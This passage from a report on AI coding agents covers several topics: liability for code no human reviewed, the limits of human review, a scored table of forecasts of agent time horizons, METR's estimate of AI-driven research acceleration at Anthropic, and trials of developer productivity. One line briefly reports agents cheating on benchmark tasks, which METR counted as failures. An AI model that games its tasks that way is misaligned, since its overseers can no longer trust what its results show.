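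It is less clear who is liable when unreviewed code fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach upends how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing rules are not ready for it. The law generally assumes that somebody reviewed the work. If StrongDM's software failed, nobody would have examined the code, designed the test that missed the problem or built the copied service that the test relied on. After a serious data leak, a company in that position might find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable care, whereas a company whose engineer had read the change and missed the fault could at least cite that review.

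Insurance probably adds to the caution about removing human review. Insurers set prices from past losses, and commercial products have included agent-written code that no human has read for little more than a year. Until insurers have a longer record, they have reason to charge extra to cover such code, exclude it or ask for human approval.

None of this requires a person to read every line. A company could have a named engineer approve a policy, such as letting agents merge upgrades of a certain library if specified tests pass, and hold that engineer responsible for the results. The policy files in Claude Ship work much like this. When companies end human review may depend as much on whether auditors, courts and insurers accept approval of a policy as on the agents' error rates.

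### How much human review adds

Human review is a weaker safeguard than these rules imply. In the LeadDev survey Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review the code those same agents had written.

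Reviewers are also short of time. Half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. If total review time stays the same, a 25% rise leaves a fifth less time for each pull request, and pull requests are also getting bigger. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated review, so it benefits if people believe that reviewers can't keep up. But Spotify, which was not promoting such a product, also found that review had become its bottleneck.

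Dan Luu goes further and thinks heavy testing can replace review. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu estimates that typical software companies ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person as the chip designer Centaur, which did not routinely use review. On this view, companies that keep review because dropping it seems risky are relying on a process that already lets many bugs through.

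To get its results, Centaur put about 55% of its engineering effort into testing. About 80% of its test machines were always generating new random tests rather than repeating old ones, a method called fuzzing. Few software companies work this way, and agents can't yet do it for them without guidance. Luu found in June 2026 that a fuzzer written by an agent often turned up real bugs within minutes but missed basic things that a hasty human would have covered. Luu warns that when a team merges hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything the tests don't check gets worse quickly.

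How much a company would lose by dropping review therefore depends on how good its reviewers are. In the earlier example of 1,000 weekly changes, ten faults pass the tests. If hurried reviewers catch only one of them, removing review lets ten faults escape instead of nine, and the company can offset this by raising its tests' catch rate from 80% to 82%. If careful reviewers catch five, the catch rate would have to rise to 90%.

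## Forecasts of capability, scored

Any date for the end of human review depends on a forecast of how good agents will become. Several well-known earlier forecasts were too high by a factor of three or more, and at least one was too low by as much. The closest was Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 estimate that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra, who now works at METR, publishes her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest dates from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posts on the forum LessWrong as ryan_greenblatt.

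| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Probability given | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR | 50% horizon doubles every seven months, which gives 7 hours by November 2026 | None | Up to 27 hours | 3.7 times too low |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | Point forecast | 75% | 10 points too high |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | Point forecast | 25 minutes in August 2025, 70 minutes in February 2026 | 3 to 10 times too high |
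| Before August 2025 | Greenblatt | 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 | A possibility, with no number | 2 h 17 min | 3.5 times too high |
| August 2025 | A LessWrong commenter | No model in 2025 with eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon | None | No model came close | Correct |
| January 2026 | Cotra | Longest 50% horizon of 24 hours by 31 December 2026 | Median, with 60% between 15 and about 40 hours | Up to 27 hours | 11% too low |
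| January 2026 | Cotra | Top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the same date | Median | 166 for GPT-6 Astra | Up to 3 points too high |
| January 2026 | Cotra | AI research almost fully automated by the same date | 10% | No sign of it by early December | None so far |
| Before spring 2026 | Greenblatt | Progress in 2026 a bit slower than in 2025 | None | About the same pace on public tests | Slightly too low |
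| March 2026 | Cotra | 50% horizon of over 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of 2026 | Best guess | Up to 27 hours, on different tasks | At least 3.7 times too high, if the tasks are comparable |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI makes AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | Under 4% | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, inferred from a METR report | Too low, if the inference holds |

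### METR's seven-month trend

METR's original paper projected in March 2025 that, if its results carried over to real software work, agents would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The projection runs to 2030, but agents are already ahead of the trend behind it. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, a doubling every seven months gives about seven hours by November 2026, and METR measured up to 27. At that rate, agents would reach a horizon of one working month in mid-2029, almost two years later than the recent doubling time implies.

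A better estimate was available at the time. METR noted in the paper that growth might have sped up in 2024, and Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months. At that rate, the forecast for November 2026 would have been 32 hours. But the faster rate was based on only about half a dozen models, so METR had a reason to prefer the longer record.

The condition about real work has held up less well than the trend. In October, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on the company's own tasks. A month-long horizon on METR's tasks in 2027 would therefore not mean that agents could do a month of ordinary company work.

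### Cotra's 24 hours

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had published, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might recently have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was a horizon too long for METR to measure properly, which she put at "probably around 40 hours".

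She also said the forecast should be scored by the longest 50% horizon that METR had reported by 31 December. She knew METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon, and that these would change the mix of tasks somewhat, but wrote that she was "not thinking too hard about that now".

Seven weeks later, Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She guessed that the horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours on the kind of software task METR uses, if anyone could measure it.

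Cotra reasoned in part that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. An hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project divides fairly well, and teams nearly always split a project of several years into smaller milestones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage a larger project and assign pieces of it to the rest. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed to understand the whole might itself take two months. But she thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of software, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

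In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours. Cotra's January forecast was 11% too low by the rule she had set. If her distribution was roughly log-normal between the median and the 80th percentile, the result fell at about its 58th percentile. METR could still publish a longer horizon before the end of the month.

### Whether the new tasks rescue the 100-hour guess

Cotra's March guess was nearly two doublings too high by the same measurement, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. But the guess was for tasks like those in METR's old set, and METR got the 27-hour figure from a set with many longer tasks.

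One estimate supports her. The index-based reconstruction that Naam used put the 80% horizon of the best models as of 1 September at 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. If the 50% horizon was five to ten times as long, it was already between 130 and 270 hours. But the estimate depends on a conversion from benchmark scores to hours, which nobody could check for horizons that long.

The direct measurements suggest the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours on the old task set in June, counting cheating as failure. When METR enlarged the set in January, one early model's estimated horizon fell by 57%, a factor of 2.3, though the new estimates generally stayed within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). For Cotra's guess to be right, the November tasks would have to shorten horizons by a factor of 3.7 or more, which is possible because METR changed the set more in November than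 in January.

Cotra wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, yet her guess is close to what it implies. Twelve hours in early February, doubling every 3.6 months, gives about 96 hours by the end of December. METR's own checks suggest lower starting points:

- Nine hours, if stray failures on very short tasks count as successes, which gives 72 hours by the end of the year.
- About 8.4 hours, after METR's rough correction for errors in the human times, which gives 67 hours.
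- About 7.2 hours without the public tasks, which gives 57 hours.

All three are still at least twice the measured 27, so an inflated starting point explains only part of the miss. The rest must come from slower growth or harder tasks.

The January forecast was therefore right about the number METR would publish, and the March guess was probably too high. But the January forecast was also lucky, because Cotra used a growth rate close to the long-run one, which METR now considers too slow, and the harder tasks may have cancelled that error. The 11% gap is also too small for the measurement to resolve, since ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move any horizon by a factor of 2.3.

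Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was less affected by saturation. The top score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she extended the trend to 169. Jaeho Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 167 on the software benchmarks alone. Newer models have since taken the lead on the full index, so the final error may be smaller than three points.

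In December 2024, Cotra registered forecasts of 2025 scores on several AI benchmarks and overestimated almost all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after her forecast.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' changes of date

*AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Two of its nearer forecasts were for 2025, and both were too high. In August 2025, a commenter in a LessWrong thread by tdo noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, which was about half the expected gain.

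Another commenter compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the scenario's accelerating curve, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. The best models may have passed four hours by November 2026, when METR's 27-hour figure implied an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 5.4 hours. If they had, the scenario was at most eleven months early on this measure, but if the horizon was still only 2.7 hours, it was early by more than that.

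The authors then moved their dates later. Around the turn of the year they published a new forecasting model, which put co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" at late 2029. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point while its staff still checked the agents' code, so the milestone measures how useful agents are and gives little evidence about whether their changes can go unreviewed.

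About three months later the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and shifted Eli Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because METR's enlarged task set had made the trend steeper and partly because of results from newly tested models. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

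In the 10 November update, all the forecasters moved this milestone to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Over 19 months, the group went from a 2027 scenario to medians around 2028 and 2029, then back to 2027. These dates refer to different milestones, so they do not form a single series.

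### What METR found at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project said METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for its November change. METR had sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

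METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

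A rate of 1.9 times the old pace is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is about 0.7. This matches the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the project's model-based forecasts.

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and faults in the model's design as explanations for the miss, but reached no strong conclusion. Some of their calculations suggest what the model lacked. To match METR's estimate, it usually needed AI to have better research judgment in September 2026 than a simpler extrapolation predicted. In the median case, that judgment equalled a median human researcher's. Lifland and colleagues also inferred that each recent point gained on the capability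 index had added more to research speed than earlier points had.

Its new dates for a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. The February date comes from keeping only the model runs that match the 1.7 figure. The date moves later if those runs must also match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The mid-2028 date comes from employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. Several of the methods use data from the same company, so they are not fully independent.

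The outcome used to score the 4% forecast is an uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by a true acceleration nearer 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the gain, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3, and the AI Futures Project's model did much better than the project thinks.

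dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. METR argues against a jump alone, but not against this combination. The choice of models matters too. Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, prepares its data in four ways when it tests for acceleration. One keeps only the models that set a record on release, for example, and another keeps only the main releases from three developers.

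The public index shows little sign of a doubling in pace. Its top score rose from 154 in January to 166 with GPT-6 Astra's release in September. That is about 18 points a year counting from January, or 14 counting from the release of the model that scored 154, compared with 15.5 before. METR's estimate includes unreleased models, so Anthropic may have sped up even if the public frontier did not. Anthropic's own index was rising by about 29 points a year.

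Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

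### Forecasts that progress would slow

In 2025, Greenblatt thought more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate, and he expected it to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025.

Other forecasters expected a slowdown. They argued that developers had made fast gains by spending far more on reinforcement learning, and could not keep multiplying that spending so quickly once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. They expected the doubling time to return to about seven months by the end of 2026.

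By spring 2026, Greenblatt had changed his mind, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he expected progress in 2026 to be "a decent amount faster" than in 2025. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he expected developers to spend much more on training. He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

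Public measurements do not yet clearly show either the slowdown or the speed-up. Greenblatt put the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months, and METR's November estimate is 3.6 months, which suggests that growth has not slowed. METR's estimate is better evidence than a direct comparison of its February and November horizons, because METR changed the tasks in between. The horizon rose from 12 hours to 27 over that period, or one doubling in about eight months, which wrongly implies a sharp slowdown. The same problem affects the scoring of Cotra's March guess.

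Some sceptical forecasts with firm dates did well. The commenter who compared GPT-5 with *AI 2027* could not see how any model would reach an 80% horizon of about three hours and 20 minutes, eight times GPT-5's, by the end of 2025. None did, and even Opus 4.6 reached only 70 minutes in February 2026.

In January Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be close to fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but in March she decided it was about right after all. By early December there was no sign that any company could meet this standard, and even the AI Futures Project expected its own, stricter milestone no earlier than 2027.

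These two sceptics made narrow claims about short periods. Karpathy's "decade of agents" was much broader, and he withdrew part of it within months.

### The errors that recur

Forecasters kept using the long-run doubling time after it had shortened. Over one year, the choice of doubling time matters only moderately. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, doubling every seven months gives 16 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months gives 49 hours. Over three years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 30. A forecaster can't tell in advance which rate will hold, so an estimate that uses only one looks much more certain than it is.

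Other forecasts relied on a test that no longer had enough hard tasks. From February to November 2026, the best public chart could not distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon, yet forecasters had to extrapolate from its latest points. The chart was also incomplete. As of May, METR had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a full record of the most capable models. The longest horizon METR reports therefore depends partly on which models it has time to test and whether it has hard enough tasks.

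The most important error for company software is treating one benchmark as representative of the whole job. Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to check with few resources as on METR's tasks. By March he thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. An agent can write its own tests for such tasks and work against them for a very long time, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. He had agents complete what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on two large software projects, although the code quality was low.

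METR's tasks are also gradable, but the agent often can't run the grader itself. Greenblatt thinks this difference matters more than the difference between METR's tasks and work that is hard to grade. If he is right, two automatically scored benchmarks can give very different horizons for the same model.

He overestimated agents on the tasks companies actually assign, though he had underestimated them on the tasks that are easiest to check. In the same post he estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's later figures suggest a factor of five to 12.

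Models that score high on many benchmarks can still fall short at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index. Someone who had forecast the index correctly would still have been wrong to conclude that these models could replace Epoch's staff.

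### Which way the misses lean

Of the 11 forecasts in the table, five were too high, four were too low and two have held up, so they were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Two of the misses were small, and two others depend on how much one trusts the measurement.

Over time, forecasters seem to have overreacted to the latest results. Forecasts of very fast progress in 2025 were too high. After GPT-5 fell short of those forecasters' hopes, Greenblatt expected slower progress in 2026, which did not happen. After Opus 4.6 beat expectations in February, Cotra's new guess was probably too high. The AI Futures Project returned to a forecast of 2027 after a single surprising report, which may be another overreaction, but it is too early to score.

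The table can't prove such a pattern. Most of these forecasts came from a few people who read the same METR charts, so the 11 forecasts are far from independent tests. Forecasts with a number and a date are also easier to score than vague ones, and the people who make them may be more careful than most forecasters.

The row most relevant to unreviewed code is the only one that forecasts the size of an 80% horizon, and that forecast was too high by a factor of at least three. Naam finds a much larger gap on company work, where *AI 2027*'s 80% horizons are more than 110 times those inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters have far more practice at predicting when agents will succeed half the time than at predicting when they will be dependable.

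The larger misses in 50% horizons were by a factor of about 3.5, equivalent to six or seven months of progress at the recent doubling time, or a little over a year at the older one. All of these forecasts were for dates less than two years ahead, and the same error in the growth rate would produce a larger miss over a longer period.

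## Forecasts of use, productivity and replacement, scored

Forecasts of what companies would do with agents are harder to score than forecasts of time horizons, because forecasters rarely specified what they would count. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic, but at Google the share was only about half by that autumn. Forecasts of productivity did worse. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it.

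### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer that you have at your company". Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer* paraphrased this as an AI that can replace Meta's mid-level engineers. The longer quotation in Sportskeeda is milder, because Zuckerberg expected the AI to be "really expensive to run" at first and to build much of the code in Meta's apps only "over time".

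He was about right if he meant an AI that can write code on request, since Karpathy says agents began to work in December 2025, but too early if he meant one that can finish an ordinary ticket. OpenAI's agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026, and 46% in October. The comparison is a little harsh because human engineers also get help from colleagues, but few managers would keep a mid-level engineer who got stuck on about half of such tasks.

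His remark about cost has held up. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agent time worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Nobody can score the part about replacing people, because "over time" gives no date.

### Ninety per cent of which code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The outer deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. He immediately added that programmers would still have to specify the software, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

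He did not say whose code he meant, and the available figures measure different things. Fortune (2026) and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* report what two companies said about themselves. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) and Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) report surveys of developers. Three other sources count pull requests in which an agent left a trace: Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026), Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), and AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026).

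| What the figure counts | Where | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that AI wrote | Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" in January 2026 | Fortune |
| New code that AI generated | Google | 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 | The Decoder |
| Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | 1,149 people surveyed by Sonar | 42% in 2025 | EconoTimes |
| Code that AI generated | Developers surveyed by JetBrains | 47% in 2026 | Cross |
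| Pull requests that an agent drafted | All of GitHub | 17% in March 2026, over 40% in September | Rojas |
| Pull requests with an agent's mark | Sample of public GitHub | 32.5% in September 2026 | Amplifying |
| Pull requests with an agent as co-author | 1 million critical open-source repositories | 2% in October 2025, 10% in May 2026 | AI World |

The forecast came true at Anthropic, though perhaps late. Amodei has not said in which month the company passed 90%. In late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, put the company-wide figure at nearly 100% and said he had not edited code by hand for more than two months. Such figures are also imprecise. In October 2026 the Claude Code team put Claude's share of its own code at about 90%, lower than Cherny's company-wide figure nine months earlier.

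Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was wrong at Google. AI wrote 25% of new code there in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in April 2026. Those shares equal odds of 1 to 3, then even odds, then 3 to 1, so the odds tripled in about twelve months and again in about six. A 90% share means odds of 9 to 1, which is one more tripling. If that takes another six to twelve months, Google would reach 90% between October 2026 and April 2027, 13 to 19 months after Amodei's deadline.

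For the industry as a whole he was further off. EconoTimes says nobody has measured the industry-wide share, but respondents to Sonar's survey put their own share at 42% for 2025, including code that AI only helped with. On GitHub, the odds that an agent had drafted a given pull request rose 3.3-fold between March and September 2026. If the odds kept growing that fast, agents would draft 90% of pull requests by about October 2027, two years later than he forecast. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is higher. It also counts pull requests, not lines of code, and misses code that a person generated with AI and submitted by hand.

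Agents have added to the work people submit more than they have replaced it. They opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. All other pull requests, calculated from the two percentages, also rose, from roughly 90 million to 160 million. Some of those must have come from agents that GitHub did not detect.

None of these figures describes unreviewed code. Google says its engineers review the AI-generated code, and Amodei's original forecast left judgments about design and security to people. His forecast could have been entirely correct with companies still checking the code.

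### From lines to tasks

Early in 2026 Amodei called the 90% forecast "a very weak criterion" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had objected that compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine, also write all the lines of software in a sense, so a share of lines says little about productivity. Amodei agreed. He complained that people had heard him predict that companies would need 90% fewer engineers, and set out a scale on which that comes last:

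- AI writes 90% of the lines.
- AI writes all of them.
- AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end, including setting up test environments and writing memos.
- AI does all of today's tasks.
- Demand for engineers falls by 90%.

He expects to see the last of these but gave no date for it.

In the same interview he guessed that coding models were speeding up work overall by 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That is a small gain for a company where AI writes nearly every line, but it is consistent with Amdahl's law, which he mentioned. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part took. If writing code takes a sixth of the time and AI cuts it to nothing, the whole job goes 1 / (1 − 1/6) = 1.2 times as fast.

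Amodei had made a bolder forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) includes the words before this, "I think… I don't know…", but its headline omits his hedges.

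This forecast has until January 2027 to come true. In October, people stepped in on more than half of the tasks of two hours or more that OpenAI's agents completed. The agents had therefore not reached "most" on these longer tasks if it means more than half of an engineer's tasks without any help, though they may have if some help is allowed. Within weeks of Davos, Amodei told Patel that end-to-end coding was "one or two years" away, which moves the deadline to early 2028.

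### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

Counting lines or pull requests can't show whether AI saves time, since AI may write longer code or split the same work into more pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by defining the tasks in advance. The 16 developers they recruited for METR had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

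The developers listed 246 real issues that they wanted to work on, taking about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. In nearly all cases the equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. It defined the effect of AI as

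S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number is a saving. The developers predicted −24%. After the study they believed the effect had been −20%. The measured effect was +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. An issue that takes an hour without AI should have taken about 46 minutes by their forecast, and it took 71.

Outside experts did worse, although METR told them about the projects and the study's design and paid more for more accurate forecasts. The 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

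The developers could tell fairly well which issues would take long, as their predicted times had a correlation with the actual ones of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They were wrong only about how AI would change those times, and they were still wrong after months of using it.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two were that developers were too optimistic about AI and that it was unreliable. The other three, which also apply to many company codebases, were that the developers knew their code very well, that the projects were large and complex, and that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them.

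The result is weaker than its fame suggests. Sixteen people is a small sample, they reported their own times, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. METR reduced the raw difference from 34% to 19% because the issues where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues also warned readers not to generalise, since AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A participant who works on LessWrong's code wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a slowdown in February was believable but one a few months later was much harder to believe, because the newer models needed far less guidance.

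### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

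Both later estimates suggest a saving, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

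The missing tasks are therefore the ones on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 50% on the other two. The true saving across all ten is 14%, but if the developer withholds those two from the trial, it measures 5%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of the people who dislike working without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran agents in the background while they did something else, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

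METR believes that the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that recent models are causing "material acceleration". A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a 6% speed-up overall, and about 20% only under assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups. The higher figure is close to Amodei's guess for early 2026 and about half of what the experts had expected from the tools of early 2025.

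Developers gave up paid work on tasks of their own choosing because they did not want to do it without AI. Some may find working with AI less tiring, which would not show up as time saved.

### More code, slightly more output

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that had adopted AI tools with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But finished tickets rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

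Tickets had not become bigger, as far as Chen and Stratton could tell. The extra code got held up in review, which took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. So a forecast that agents would raise output by a quarter would have been about right for pull requests but at least double the actual increase in finished work.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. The agents improved a great deal over that year, so the fall probably reflects more realistic estimates, more time spent checking, or different respondents. METR's first trial is a reason not to rely heavily on either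 the 68% or the 26%.

### Programmers' jobs

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers, so their data are compatible with a loss of one engineering job in ten. Their method would also miss a decline that hit all firms alike, for instance if companies without agents stopped hiring programmers because they expected to adopt agents soon. Their data end in March 2026, before agents' share of pull requests more than doubled.

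Slower hiring may come before layoffs. When agents were writing about half of Alphabet's code, its finance chief said they helped engineers do more "with the current footprint". Computer Weekly took this as a sign that the company does not need to expand its software workforce. Neither Zuckerberg nor Amodei said when the number of programmers would fall, so the fact that it has not fallen yet does not count against their forecasts.

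### Forecasts that agents would disappoint

*No Work for Coders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates from around late 2024, judging by the products it calls new. It predicted that AI would take over certain coding tasks but not whole programming jobs, and that people would still specify programs, work with colleagues and turn business needs into designs "for now". Two years later the prediction is still mostly correct, though "for now" makes it hard to refute. The article was less accurate in describing the tools as good mainly for routine code.

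The sceptical article's list of work that AI would not soon take over from people is almost the same as the one Amodei, an optimistic executive, gave in March 2025. Their forecasts differed in how much of the other work AI would take over.

Karpathy's October 2025 forecast of a "decade of agents" is the clearest case of one that was too pessimistic about use, because agents were writing most of his own code within two months. The part of the forecast about agents working as employees has nine years left.

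### Whether use ran early and capability late

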